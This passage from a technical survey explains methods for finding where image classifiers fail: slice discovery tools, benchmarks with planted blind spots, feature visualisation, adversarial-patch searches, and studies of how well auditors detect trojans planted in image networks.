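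The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the errors matter relative to the embedding. Suppose the classifier has labelled an arthritic knee "healthy". In group A, 90 per cent of the knees are arthritic and the classifier labels 80 per cent of all the group's knees "healthy", so the bracket is $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. In group B both figures are 50 per cent, so the bracket is 0.25. With $\gamma=1$, the label and output favour group A by a factor of 2.9. With $\gamma=10$ the factor is about 39,000, so the image will join group A unless its embedding fits group B far better. If $\gamma$ is too low, the groups look coherent but mix right and wrong answers, and if it is too high, the images in a group may have only an error in common.

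Domino models the label and the output separately because the loss alone does not distinguish a missed case from a false alarm. Eyuboglu and colleagues fit 25 groups and return those with the largest value of

$$\sum_c\big|q_j(c)-p_j(c)\big|,$$

which compares how often the classifier outputs each label with how often that label is correct. This measure can miss a bad group. If half the knees in a group were arthritic and the classifier got every knee wrong, it would still label half of them "arthritic", and the score would be zero. Such groups should be uncommon, because the mixture model fits better when it puts missed cases and false alarms in separate groups.

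Domino also suggests a description of each slice. It takes the average embedding of the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose text embedding best matches the difference. In tests on photographs with planted faults, the name of the failing group or a synonym ranked first among thousands of phrases in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of fault.

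### PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map

Plumb and colleagues keep the errors from being swamped by shrinking the embedding. Their method, PlaneSpot, examines one class at a time. It takes the classifier's own embedding of each image and compresses it to two coordinates with scvis, a program that biologists use to identify types of cell. Similar images should end up close together on the resulting map. PlaneSpot scales the coordinates $s_{i1}$ and $s_{i2}$ to run from 0 to 1 and adds the classifier's confidence $h_i$ in the correct class, multiplied by a weight $w$:

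$$r_i=(s_{i1},\;s_{i2},\;w\,h_i).$$

A Gaussian mixture model then divides these points into roughly oval clusters. The program chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters.

PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A cluster of 50 images with 40 errors scores $0.8\times40=32$. A cluster of 1,000 images with 150 errors scores $0.15\times150=22.5$, and a cluster of 10 images that are all wrong scores 10. The ranking therefore favours large clusters with high error rates, and a small cluster can rank low even if the classifier gets every image in it wrong.

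Both the confidence and the compression help PlaneSpot find blind spots. On 20 artificial problems that Plumb and colleagues used for tuning, it found 95 per cent of the planted blind spots with a small weight on confidence and 57 per cent without it. On 50 other problems, it found 85 per cent after compression to two coordinates and 53 per cent after compression to sixteen.

### Searching for one region, or for rules

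Domino and PlaneSpot assign every image to a group. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for a single region of the embedding space where the loss is high. An image with embedding $z_i$ gets the weight

$$k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2,\;0\big),$$

which is 1 at the centre $\mu$ and falls to 0 at a distance set by $\tau$. The program adjusts the centre and the width to maximise the weighted average loss. The total weight must stay above a minimum, usually 2 per cent of the number of images, so that the region cannot shrink to a few bad examples. To find more regions, the program reduces the loss of the images it has already covered and searches again. For a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces, Spotlight returned groups such as faces in profile, young children and faces in shadow. The images with the highest individual losses had no such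 common theme.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presents Barlow, a method that looks for simple rules describing where a classifier fails. Barlow takes its features from a separate, adversarially trained network, because people find pictures of such a network's features easier to recognise. A program selects the 20 features that are most informative about whether the classifier will fail and builds a short decision tree from them. For purses, one rule was that a feature resembling a buckle had a low value. The classifier was wrong on 42 per cent of the purses that met this rule, compared with 31 per cent of all purses. The purses that met the rule accounted for 64 per cent of the classifier's errors on the class. Barlow ranks groups by error rate multiplied by their share of all errors, which gives the same order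 as PlaneSpot's formula.

### A test with known blind spots

To measure how many blind spots a method misses, a tester has to know all of them, which is not possible with photographs. Plumb and colleagues therefore created SpotCheck, which uses artificial images. Each image has a plain or speckled background and may contain squares, rectangles, circles or text in different sizes, colours and textures. A ResNet-18 classifies each image by whether it contains a square.

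They generated 100 configurations, each with its own images and network. In each, six to eight features vary between images, and the network has one to three blind spots. Five to seven features define each blind spot, for example an orange, striped square together with text on a speckled background. To plant a blind spot, they gave every training image in it the wrong label. The trained networks were about 99 per cent accurate on images outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them, so there was little room for other blind spots.

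Each method received the test images that contained squares and could return up to ten slices. Let $\Psi_m$ be a planted blind spot and $\hat\Psi_k$ a slice. The slice belongs to the blind spot if enough of its images come from it:

$$\frac{|\hat\Psi_k\cap\Psi_m|}{|\hat\Psi_k|}\ge\lambda_p .$$

Several slices may belong to the same blind spot, because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can combine them. Let $R_m$ be the share of the images in $\Psi_m$ that appear in at least one slice belonging to it. The method has found the blind spot if $R_m$ is at least $\lambda_r$. With $M$ blind spots, the discovery rate is

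$$\mathrm{DR}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\big(R_m\ge\lambda_r\big),$$

and with $K$ slices, the false discovery rate is

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\Big(\max_m\frac{|\hat\Psi_k\cap\Psi_m|}{|\hat\Psi_k|}<\lambda_p\Big),$$

the share of slices that belong to no blind spot. Both thresholds were 0.8 in SpotCheck.

For example, suppose a network has one blind spot of 100 images. One slice has 50 images, 45 of them from the blind spot, and another has 40 images, 36 of them from the blind spot. Both slices are 90 per cent pure, so they belong to the blind spot. Together they contain 81 of its 100 images, so the method has found it. A third slice has 60 images, but only 19 come from the blind spot, so it does not belong to the blind spot and counts as a false discovery.

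Plumb and colleagues then planted blind spots in networks trained on photographs. The networks using COCO were trained to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the blind spots were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". The networks using OpenImages, another large collection, were trained to distinguish birds from other animals, and each blind spot was one kind of bird. The table gives the average results.

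| Method | Embedding | SpotCheck, discovery | SpotCheck, false discovery | COCO, discovery | OpenImages, discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | The classifier's own | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | The classifier's own | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | A separate robust network | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Blind spots were much harder to find in photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues relaxed the thresholds. They set both to 0.5 for COCO, and for OpenImages they required a method to cover only 30 per cent of a blind spot. The best method still missed about half of the planted blind spots in COCO.

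PlaneSpot's lead is less certain with photographs. Most of the standard errors there are 0.04 to 0.05, so the 0.04 difference between PlaneSpot and Domino on OpenImages could easily be chance. Plumb and colleagues also designed both PlaneSpot and the test, though they tuned the main setting of every method on the same 20 separate problems.

The low false discovery rates also call for caution. They exclude every configuration in which a method found no blind spot, which favors a method like Barlow that often found none. There are no such rates for photographs, because a network trained on COCO probably has natural blind spots besides the planted ones, and a slice that matches none of the planted ones might be a real discovery.

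### What makes a blind spot hard to find

Every method had a lower discovery rate on networks with more blind spots. This matters because earlier tests mostly used networks with only one. Plumb and colleagues cite work showing that fixing one blind spot often makes others worse, so a developer who has found only one of three may do harm by fixing it.

All the methods except Spotlight also found fewer of the rarer blind spots. Each additional feature used to define a blind spot in SpotCheck roughly halves the share of images that fit, so a blind spot defined by seven features is about a quarter as common as one defined by five.

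Plumb and colleagues wanted to check on COCO whether blind spots are harder to find when a network has more of them and when they are narrower. Only 65 of the 90 networks learned all of their planted blind spots, and networks with several to learn were more likely to miss the narrow ones. Narrow blind spots made up 54 per cent of those learned when there was one to learn, but 40 per cent when there were three. The effect of number therefore couldn't be separated from the effect of narrowness. Plumb and colleagues then trained more networks that varied only one of the two, and found that each made discovery harder. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a network had one broad blind spot, but worse when it had several.

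The methods often put several blind spots into one slice. Of the images in blind spots that PlaneSpot missed in SpotCheck, 57 per cent were in slices that mixed two or more blind spots, and most of the rest were in slices with too many images from outside any blind spot. For the other three methods, 33 to 39 per cent were in mixed slices. A slice that combines zebras with elephants and people may have a very high error rate, but the viewer has to notice that it shows two separate faults.

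The clustering step, rather than the embedding, usually caused this mixing. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's maps for the ten configurations with the worst mixing, and in eight of them a person could easily see the blind spots as separate groups. PlaneSpot's use of confidence as a third coordinate may contribute, because that coordinate is nearly the same for two different groups on which the classifier always fails.

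The best settings depend on blind spots that an auditor does not yet know. On the tuning problems, Spotlight found 88 per cent of blind spots when its minimum region was either 1 or 2 per cent of the images, but only about half when the minimum was 0.5 or 4 per cent. The 1 and 2 per cent settings also differed considerably in how well they found blind spots of different rarity. An auditor has no planted faults to tune on, and one network may have both large and small blind spots, so a single setting may not suit them all.

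### Which embedding to use

When Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP's embedding with the classifier's own, Domino's discovery rate in SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80, about the same as Spotlight's, and its false discovery rate fell from 0.07 to 0.02. They suggest that CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web, is better suited to photographs than to artificial shapes.

Eyuboglu and colleagues found the opposite in their own tests of 1,235 trained networks with planted faults, which covered photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each fault came from a subclass that was rare in training, a correlation between the label and another property, or wrong labels concentrated in one subclass. They measured precision at 10, the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the planted group. On photographs, precision was nearly 15 percentage points higher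 with CLIP than with the classifier's own embedding. It was just as high with BiT, which was trained on images without captions, so the advantage did not come from language alone.

Whether the classifier's own embedding works depends partly on the kind of fault. If a network relies on a shortcut, its embedding has to represent that shortcut. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the gap between CLIP and the classifier's own embedding was much smaller for faults due to a correlation. But a network may fail on a rare group because it never learned to distinguish that group from others. The group's images are then scattered among the rest in the network's embedding, so clustering cannot group them.

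An outside embedding can separate groups that the classifier confuses, but only if they differ in ways the outside network has learned to represent. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained new embeddings on X-rays and radiologists' reports. Radiologists rarely mention the hospital tag, so such an embedding might not separate tagged from untagged images. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses reports and other records along with the images to find slices. This would help only if the property that causes the errors appears in those records.

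In SpotCheck, methods that used the classifier's own embedding were less sensitive to which features defined a blind spot. All four methods had trouble when the definition included whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. An auditor can run the same method with both kinds of embedding, since the clustering takes little compute. On a modern processor, d'Eon and colleagues found each Spotlight region in less than a minute.

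### Planted and natural blind spots

Blind spots created by mislabelling are probably easier to find than most natural ones. A network can give every orange, striped square the wrong label only if it can distinguish those squares from other images, so its embedding must separate them to some extent. This helps PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use that embedding. The errors are also unusually concentrated. Accuracy inside a SpotCheck blind spot is close to zero, whereas the collapsed-lung detector was only moderately worse on patients without a chest drain.

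Plumb and colleagues tried less extreme ways of planting blind spots on 50 configurations, with little success. When they mislabelled half of the images in a blind spot instead of all of them, 36 of the 50 networks learned the intended faults. When they mislabelled 30 per cent, 5 did. When they left the group out of the training data, none did, presumably because the networks could recognise squares there from what they had learned elsewhere. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that real blind spots seldom come from a group in which every label is wrong, and that nobody knows whether real and planted blind spots differ in ways that affect the methods.

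The faults in Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests are closer to natural ones. Rare subclasses made up 1 to 10 per cent of their class, and at most 30 per cent of the labels in a mislabelled subclass were wrong. Domino correctly identified 36 per cent of the planted slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

For faults due to a correlation, though, Domino's mixture model did worse than a baseline that used no embedding. The baseline sorted the images by their correct label and the classifier's output, which put all the missed cases in one pile and all the false alarms in another. If a network relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the cases it misses will have no drain, so the pile of missed cases is already nearly the right slice. An auditor who suspects a shortcut should therefore look through these piles before trying anything more complicated.

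Plumb and colleagues also examined maps of networks trained without planted faults. Many blind spots that other researchers had reported were visible, but often in forms that a clustering program would probably miss. Frisbees without dogs or people appeared as scattered outliers. Baseball gloves held by people away from a baseball field had no clear edge because confidence fell gradually from one part of the map to another. Ties without people formed several groups, including one of cats wearing ties. A blind spot that Barlow had found, tiger cats not shown in a close-up of the face, did not appear on the map.

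The maps sometimes suggested a more precise description of a fault. Earlier research had concluded that an ImageNet classifier recognised a tench, a kind of fish, by the hands of the person holding it. On the map, confidence was low mainly for tench under water. Plumb and colleagues collected 40 new web pictures each of tench held by people, in nets and under water. The classifier got 40, 39 and 35 right, respectively. Tench in nets have no hands around them, so the earlier explanation looks doubtful, but five mistakes are only weak evidence that the classifier struggles with tench under water.

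To avoid choosing a class whose faults they already knew, the researchers asked a colleague to pick one, and the colleague chose "library". The map showed that the classifier had low confidence on library exteriors and on pictures of a single bookshelf. The low confidence on bookshelves may reflect a problem with the labels, because ImageNet has a separate class for bookcases. This informal test revealed weaknesses that the researchers didn't know in advance, but people found them by exploring the map, without PlaneSpot's clustering.

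### Hypotheses in words

Clustering works less well for faults that depend on how objects relate to each other, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Such faults are especially common in object detection, where a network draws a box around each object instead of giving the whole image one label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, therefore start with hypotheses in ordinary language and test each one against the relevant part of the image. (The method's first version had the name *SliceLens* (2025).)

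The hypotheses come from two sources. A language model receives a description of the task and lists situations that are likely to cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". A second process describes regions of sample images in words, looks for recurring properties and turns them into further hypotheses.

For each hypothesis, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then looks at each region and judges whether the hypothesis is true of it. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are its raw scores for the two answers, the match is

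$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

If the hypothesis describes a real fault, errors should become more common as $c$ rises. The program takes the regions with $c$ above 0.5, sorts them by $c$ and slides a window along the list. It fits a straight line to the errors in each window and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2.

Because the method takes the steepest slope, chance can easily produce a positive result. If a window contains five regions with matches of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the network is wrong only on the last, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. Larger windows would reduce this problem. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation between the match and the errors. It performed about as well, and its results held up after a correction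 for testing many hypotheses.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, GESD, from more than 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three researchers collected the errors of four object detectors and one segmentation network, then wrote 42 descriptions of recurring faults, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the descriptions. These faults arose naturally, which is a clear advance on planted ones. But Zhang and colleagues replaced the networks' outputs with the correct answers wherever an error fitted none of the descriptions, so the methods tested on GESD never had to deal with the miscellaneous errors that an auditor would face.

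On the detection part, GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73. The best competitor, *HiBug2*, which tags images with visual attributes and searches for combinations with many errors, scored 0.63. GH-ESD returned 102 hypotheses, while *HiBug2* returned 3,666 combinations of tags. About 74 per cent of GH-ESD's hypotheses were related to a known fault, compared with 36 per cent for *HiBug2*. However, the language model that made these judgements had also helped to write GH-ESD's hypotheses.

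Most of GH-ESD's success came from general knowledge about what is difficult to see. Its precision at 10 was 0.62 when it used only the hypotheses that the language model had proposed from the task description, and 0.21 when it used only those drawn from the images. Hypotheses about a hospital's own peculiarities, such as its tag, would have to come mainly from the images, so the method may be weakest at finding the faults that an auditor is least likely to guess. Zhang and colleagues note that their list of hypotheses may be incomplete, and that statistics alone may not reveal a fault with few examples in the data.

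Slices are also useful for systems other than classifiers. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups the tests of a language-model system that repairs software, so that after a change, developers can first rerun the groups it is most likely to affect.

### Scores from different tests

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on ordinary image classifiers. The table gives precision at 10 for three collections with known shortcuts. NICO++ contains objects in various settings, and in this test 95 per cent of the training images followed the planted association between object and setting. FACTS first strengthens a network's reliance on shortcuts and then looks for slices. ViG-FACTS is a later variant.

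| Method | Land and water birds | Blond hair | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| ViG-FACTS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

All four methods have a perfect score on the bird photographs, so those photographs no longer distinguish them. NICO++ still does, but GH-ESD is only slightly ahead of ViG-FACTS there. With a weaker association of 90 per cent, ViG-FACTS scored 0.67 and GH-ESD 0.66.

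These scores can be compared only with others in the table. *CB-SLICE* reports a precision at 10 of 0.53 for Domino with an ordinary network on the same collection of bird images, while Zhang and colleagues report 1.00. One likely reason is that *CB-SLICE* took its held-out images from the training data, in which land birds on water and water birds on land are rare. It also used a different rule to choose the number of slices. Spotlight scored only 0.05 in this test, although it had found 79 per cent of the blind spots in SpotCheck.

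A bad slice can also score well on precision at 10, because the measure covers only the first ten images. In the *CB-SLICE* test with the ordinary network, about half of the ten most typical images in Domino's matching slices belonged to the failing groups, but only 5 per cent of the images in the whole slices did. A person who looked only at the top ten might spot the pattern, but a program that retrained the network on the whole slice would mostly be using the wrong images.

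Zhang and colleagues' repair experiment shows that precision at 10 may be a poor guide to how useful a slice is. Domino and FACTS both scored 0.90 for blond hair. When the researchers retrained the classifier's last layer in the same way with each method's slices, accuracy on the worst group was 82.7 per cent with Domino's slices and 60.0 per cent with those from FACTS.

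## Synthesising inputs that trigger a failure

Error grouping and attribution maps can reveal only faults that appear in the auditor's data. If the X-rays all come from hospitals that print no tag, neither method can show what the arthritis network would do with a tag. They also miss failures caused by an odd combination, such as a baseball next to a whale, unless the data include that combination. Casper and colleagues (2023) add that an auditor who has images that trigger the fault may learn as much by looking directly at how the network handles them.

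Synthesis methods avoid this limit by using the network itself to build new inputs. Once a person recognises what such an input depicts, they can test whether the same thing in a real image causes a failure.

### Optimising an image to excite a unit

Feature visualisation works like the search for an adversarial example, but it starts from random noise and tries to excite one unit of the network. The unit can be a single neuron, a channel (the same neuron applied at every position in the image) or the logit of a label. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$, the program looks for

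$$\max_x\;\mathbb E_t\big[a(t(x))\big]-\lambda R(x),$$

where $t$ is a small random shift, rotation or change of scale, and $R$ penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization* that without the extra terms, the result is mostly fine-grained, repetitive noise. This noise strongly excites the unit without resembling anything recognisable, much as an adversarial example does. Moving the image slightly at each step suppresses the noise, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops exciting the unit when it moves.

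In their experience, maximising a label's logit gives better pictures than maximising its probability, perhaps because a program can raise a probability just by making the other labels less likely. If the logits for "arthritis" and "healthy" are both 2, the probability of arthritis is 50 per cent. Lowering the "healthy" logit to −2 raises that probability to 98 per cent without adding any sign of arthritis to the image.

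A synthesised image can separate what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. If the ten X-rays that most activate a unit all show both a tag and an arthritic joint, we can't tell which one the unit responds to. An image built from noise needs to contain only what raises the activation. But a single synthesised image can mislead. One neuron's image showed the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several images and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mainly to fur texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, so a unit may not correspond to any one thing.

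The program can produce more realistic pictures by using an image generator trained on photographs. But this makes it harder to tell which parts of the picture reflect the network under test and which come from the generator.

### Failures found with an activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used feature visualisation to find faults that nobody had planted. They ran a million training images through InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, and recorded the activations of one layer at one random position in each image. They laid these out on a flat map with similar activations close together, divided the map into cells and averaged the activations in each cell. They then used feature visualisation to turn each average into a picture. They estimated the support that an activation vector $e$ gives to label $k$ as $e\cdot\nabla_eF_k$,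 where $F_k$ is the label's logit.

To compare two labels, the researchers sorted the pictures by how much more each supported one label than the other. One feature that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like the red stitching on a baseball, and also seemed to respond to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". A feature that supported "steam locomotive" also favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel", probably because air tanks are round and metallic too. Noodles favoured "wok" over "frying pan".

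Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about 40% of the photographs, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. Patches optimised directly against a network work far more reliably, but a person designed these from an understanding of the network, after the atlas had exposed faults that no one had known to look for.

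An atlas shows only activations that occurred in the sampled images. It could reveal the baseball because ImageNet contains baseballs, even if none is next to a whale. Averaging can hide a feature if the cells are too large. Carter and colleagues chose which labels to compare and tested only one network. They note that some comparisons reveal no patch like the baseball.

### Patches from an image generator

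An atlas does not show how a feature interacts with the rest of an image, and a fault may depend on both. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, therefore search for a patch that changes the label of a particular kind of image. A program could optimise the patch's pixels directly, but the result tends to be a busy texture that is hard to describe. They use the generator BigGAN to draw the patch and search for a change $\delta$ to the generator's inner numbers:

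$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb E_{x,t,l}\Big[\ell\big(f(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y^*\big)+R\Big].$$

Here $A$ draws the patch, transforms it by $t$ and pastes it into image $x$ at position $l$. The loss $\ell$ is small when the network gives the wrong label $y^*$, and $R$ penalises rough textures. The image, transformation and position vary at random, so the patch cannot depend on the peculiarities of one image. Further terms can make the patch look realistic but unlike the target class, because a patch that depicted a fly would explain little about why the network mistakes bees for flies.

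The patches that turned "bee" into "fly" contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network associates a bee plus colourful balls with a fly. But the patches might have worked because of some hidden pattern in their pixels, so the researchers pasted in a photograph of a traffic light, a real object with coloured circles. In one photograph the network had been 55 per cent confident of a bee, and with the traffic light it was 97 per cent confident of a fly.

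This copy-and-paste test is much better evidence than the synthetic patch alone, but the published examples are favourable. For most of the attacks, Casper and colleagues tried ten natural objects and show the six photographs out of 50 in which the object most raised the network's confidence in the wrong label. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept. They also printed ten of their best patches and photographed each next to nine household objects. The network's confidence in the intended wrong label averaged 0.31 and varied widely, so some of the patches work when printed, but not reliably.

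### Searching for natural patches

In the traffic-light example, a person had to recognise the circles and think of an object to paste. SNAFUE, which Casper and colleagues introduced in their 2023 study, automates that step. The program makes ten synthetic patches for a chosen mistake, then computes the tested network's embeddings of those patches and of about 265,000 natural images. It finds the 300 natural images whose embeddings are most similar to the patches', leaving out any image for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely labels. It then pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the wrong label.

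Some numbers in the embedding matter more than others. If number $j$ has mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ across the synthetic patches, the program multiplies it by

$$w_j=\max\big(0,\;1-s_j/m_j\big).$$

If the values for three patches are 4, 5 and 6, the weight is $1-1/5=0.8$. If they are 0, 0 and 9, the standard deviation exceeds the mean and the weight is zero. The comparison therefore relies on what the successful patches share.

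SNAFUE found working natural patches for all nine copy-and-paste failures on ImageNet that its makers knew of from earlier work. They then ran it on every ImageNet class, targeting the five labels that a ResNet-18 most often confused with that class. For example, adding a picture of a cat makes the network label a photocopier "printer", and adding pictures of young children makes it label a bicycle for two "tricycle", presumably because children often appear with tricycles in the training data.

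Of the 50,000 natural patches from this search, 6.9 per cent changed the label to the target at least half the time, compared with 10.4 per cent of patches cut from photographs of the target class. An unrelated object can thus be nearly as effective as part of a real example of the target, but most of the patches seldom worked. Targets unlike the original were harder still: when the researchers tried to make the network label clothing as vehicles, street signs or traffic lights, only one natural patch in 1,000 succeeded at least half the time.

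SNAFUE also reintroduces some dependence on data, because it cannot return an object that is missing from its collection. Even when the researchers added the exact pictures that triggered four planted faults, the program returned the right picture among its top ten for only two of the faults. In other cases the ten images had no obvious common theme, or shared so many themes that a person could not tell which one mattered.

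### Twelve planted faults

To compare synthesis methods, Casper and colleagues trained 12 trojans into a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs. They chose triggers that the public would recognise. The table gives the range of success rates, meaning how often the trigger produced the intended wrong label.

| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley face gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
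| Style | The whole image redrawn in a certain texture | Jaguar fur gives "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is really in the scene | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any image, and the other half worked only on images of one class. For example, a strawberry produced the label "goose" only in pictures of red wolves.

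They first tested 16 attribution methods on 100 images that already contained a patch trigger, and measured how closely each map matched the patch's true position. An auditor would rarely have such images. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the output, consistently did better than a plain edge detector. Five others, including LIME and the input gradient, were modestly better on average.

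The scoring may be somewhat harsh because it rewards a map for highlighting the whole patch. If the network recognises the smiley face by its eyes alone, a map that correctly highlights only the eyes gets a low score. Occlusion produces blocky maps, which suit a square target. Still, an auditor who saw a map no better than an outline drawing would have little reason to suspect the patch.

The main experiment tested nine synthesis methods, none of which had access to the triggers. Four were versions of feature visualisation. They targeted either the wrong label's logit or the inner neurons that most increased it, and built the image either from waves or with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The fifth method, TABOR, tries to reconstruct a trojan's trigger. The sixth optimises a patch pixel by pixel, and the seventh is SNAFUE. The last two draw patches with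 a generator. One is the 2021 method, and the other retrains the generator so it can produce many different patches.

Each method produced ten pictures per trojan. A separate group of 100 people saw each method's pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. A tenth group saw the pictures from all nine methods, which brought the total to 1,000 people.

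On average, no single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. The two generator methods, SNAFUE, and one version of feature visualisation did best, while TABOR and the images built from waves showed no convincing success. Pictures of inner neurons helped less than pictures of the label's logit, probably because several neurons together recognise a trigger and many of the neurons shown had little to do with it. People who saw all the pictures did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. No method worked in general for style trojans.

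The style trojans lower the averages considerably. The best result in the study was 49 per cent, but if people only guessed on the four style trojans, they must have been right about 67 per cent of the time on the other eight. The methods were therefore fairly good at revealing objects and poor at revealing textures that cover the whole image. The poor result on textures would matter to an auditor worried about a new scanner's graininess.

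### The 2024 competition

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) invited others to beat the 49 per cent and report the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Yun's team set a new record with an improved version of the method that retrains a generator. The organisers' results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, ranks a method called FEUD second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth.

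FEUD first optimises a patch, then uses one program to describe it in words and another to redraw it as a realistic picture that fits the description. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that people identified the clownfish trojan 92 per cent of the time, the sandwich 88 per cent and the fork 85 per cent, but the apple only 3 per cent. FEUD, the runner-up, averaged about 45 per cent over all 12 trojans, which was below the old record.

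Prototype Generation builds images that excite a label's logit, with few restrictions on how they look. Its developers found that strong features learned from ordinary training images tended to hide subtler ones, such as a trojan. For example, the image that most excites the "cicada" logit may show a cicada, even if a trojan also makes the network respond to forks. Changing the objective reduced this problem but did not remove it. The same problem probably affects other methods.

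The organisers had also planted four secret trojans. For these, the entrants had to name the trigger without a list of options. Each trigger was an object in the scene. The table shows the entrants' guesses.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
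| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

This is the best evidence so far that these tools can discover a fault their users could not name. The four trojans were also fairly weak, with success rates of 18 to 40 per cent. SNAFUE wrongly identified a barrel as the trigger for "drum", which was a carrot, and boxing gloves as the trigger for "punching bag", which was a potted plant. A barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves are used with a punching bag, so SNAFUE had apparently found ordinary associations instead of the planted ones.

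The entrants had some help. They knew that there were four trojans and that the triggers were natural objects. They apparently also knew the wrong labels, since the competition report marks only the triggers as secret. The two entries that named all four triggers also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for instance, ranked words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them. An auditor could make the same kind of comparison if the developer had adapted a public network and the original was available. But the comparison would not reveal a fault that the original shared.

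### Visualisations of abnormal networks

A less demanding test is whether a fault changes the pictures at all. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, compared 24 abnormal ResNet-50 networks with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random seed. They used four attribution methods and one form of feature visualisation, caricatures. A caricature of an image is a new image, optimised to excite a layer in the same pattern as the original but more strongly.

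Let $z$ be the abnormal network's picture for an input, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the normal networks' pictures for the same input, and $d$ a measure of visual difference. The anomaly score is

$$A=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(z_i,z_j)}.$$

If the normal networks' pictures differ from one another by 0.2 on average, and the abnormal network's picture differs from them by 0.3, the score is 1.5. A method detected an abnormal network if that network's average score over 50 images was higher than that of every normal network.

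All five methods detected networks trained on very noisy or restyled images, but those networks had clearly lower accuracy, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. The table covers the 14 networks with subtler faults. The shortcut networks were trained on images with the number of the correct class printed in a corner.

| Method | Trojan (6 networks) | Shortcut (4) | Blurred faces in training (1) | One class left out of training (3) |
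|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures detected every trojan without an image that contained the trigger, but half of these trojans came from training sets with a very large share of altered images, so they should have been easy to detect. Networks trained without one class (backpack, academic gown or Welsh springer spaniel) misclassified every image of that class. A few labelled photographs of the class would have revealed this fault, but the networks' caricatures looked normal. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that leaving out one class hardly changes a network's features, because classes share most of them.

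Another test was whether the anomaly score was highest on the images that a network handled abnormally. Scores from attribution maps identified images with a trojan's trigger very well, with areas under the ROC curve of at least 0.94. Most of the areas for caricatures were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. An auditor might therefore learn from the caricatures that something was wrong without learning which images were affected.

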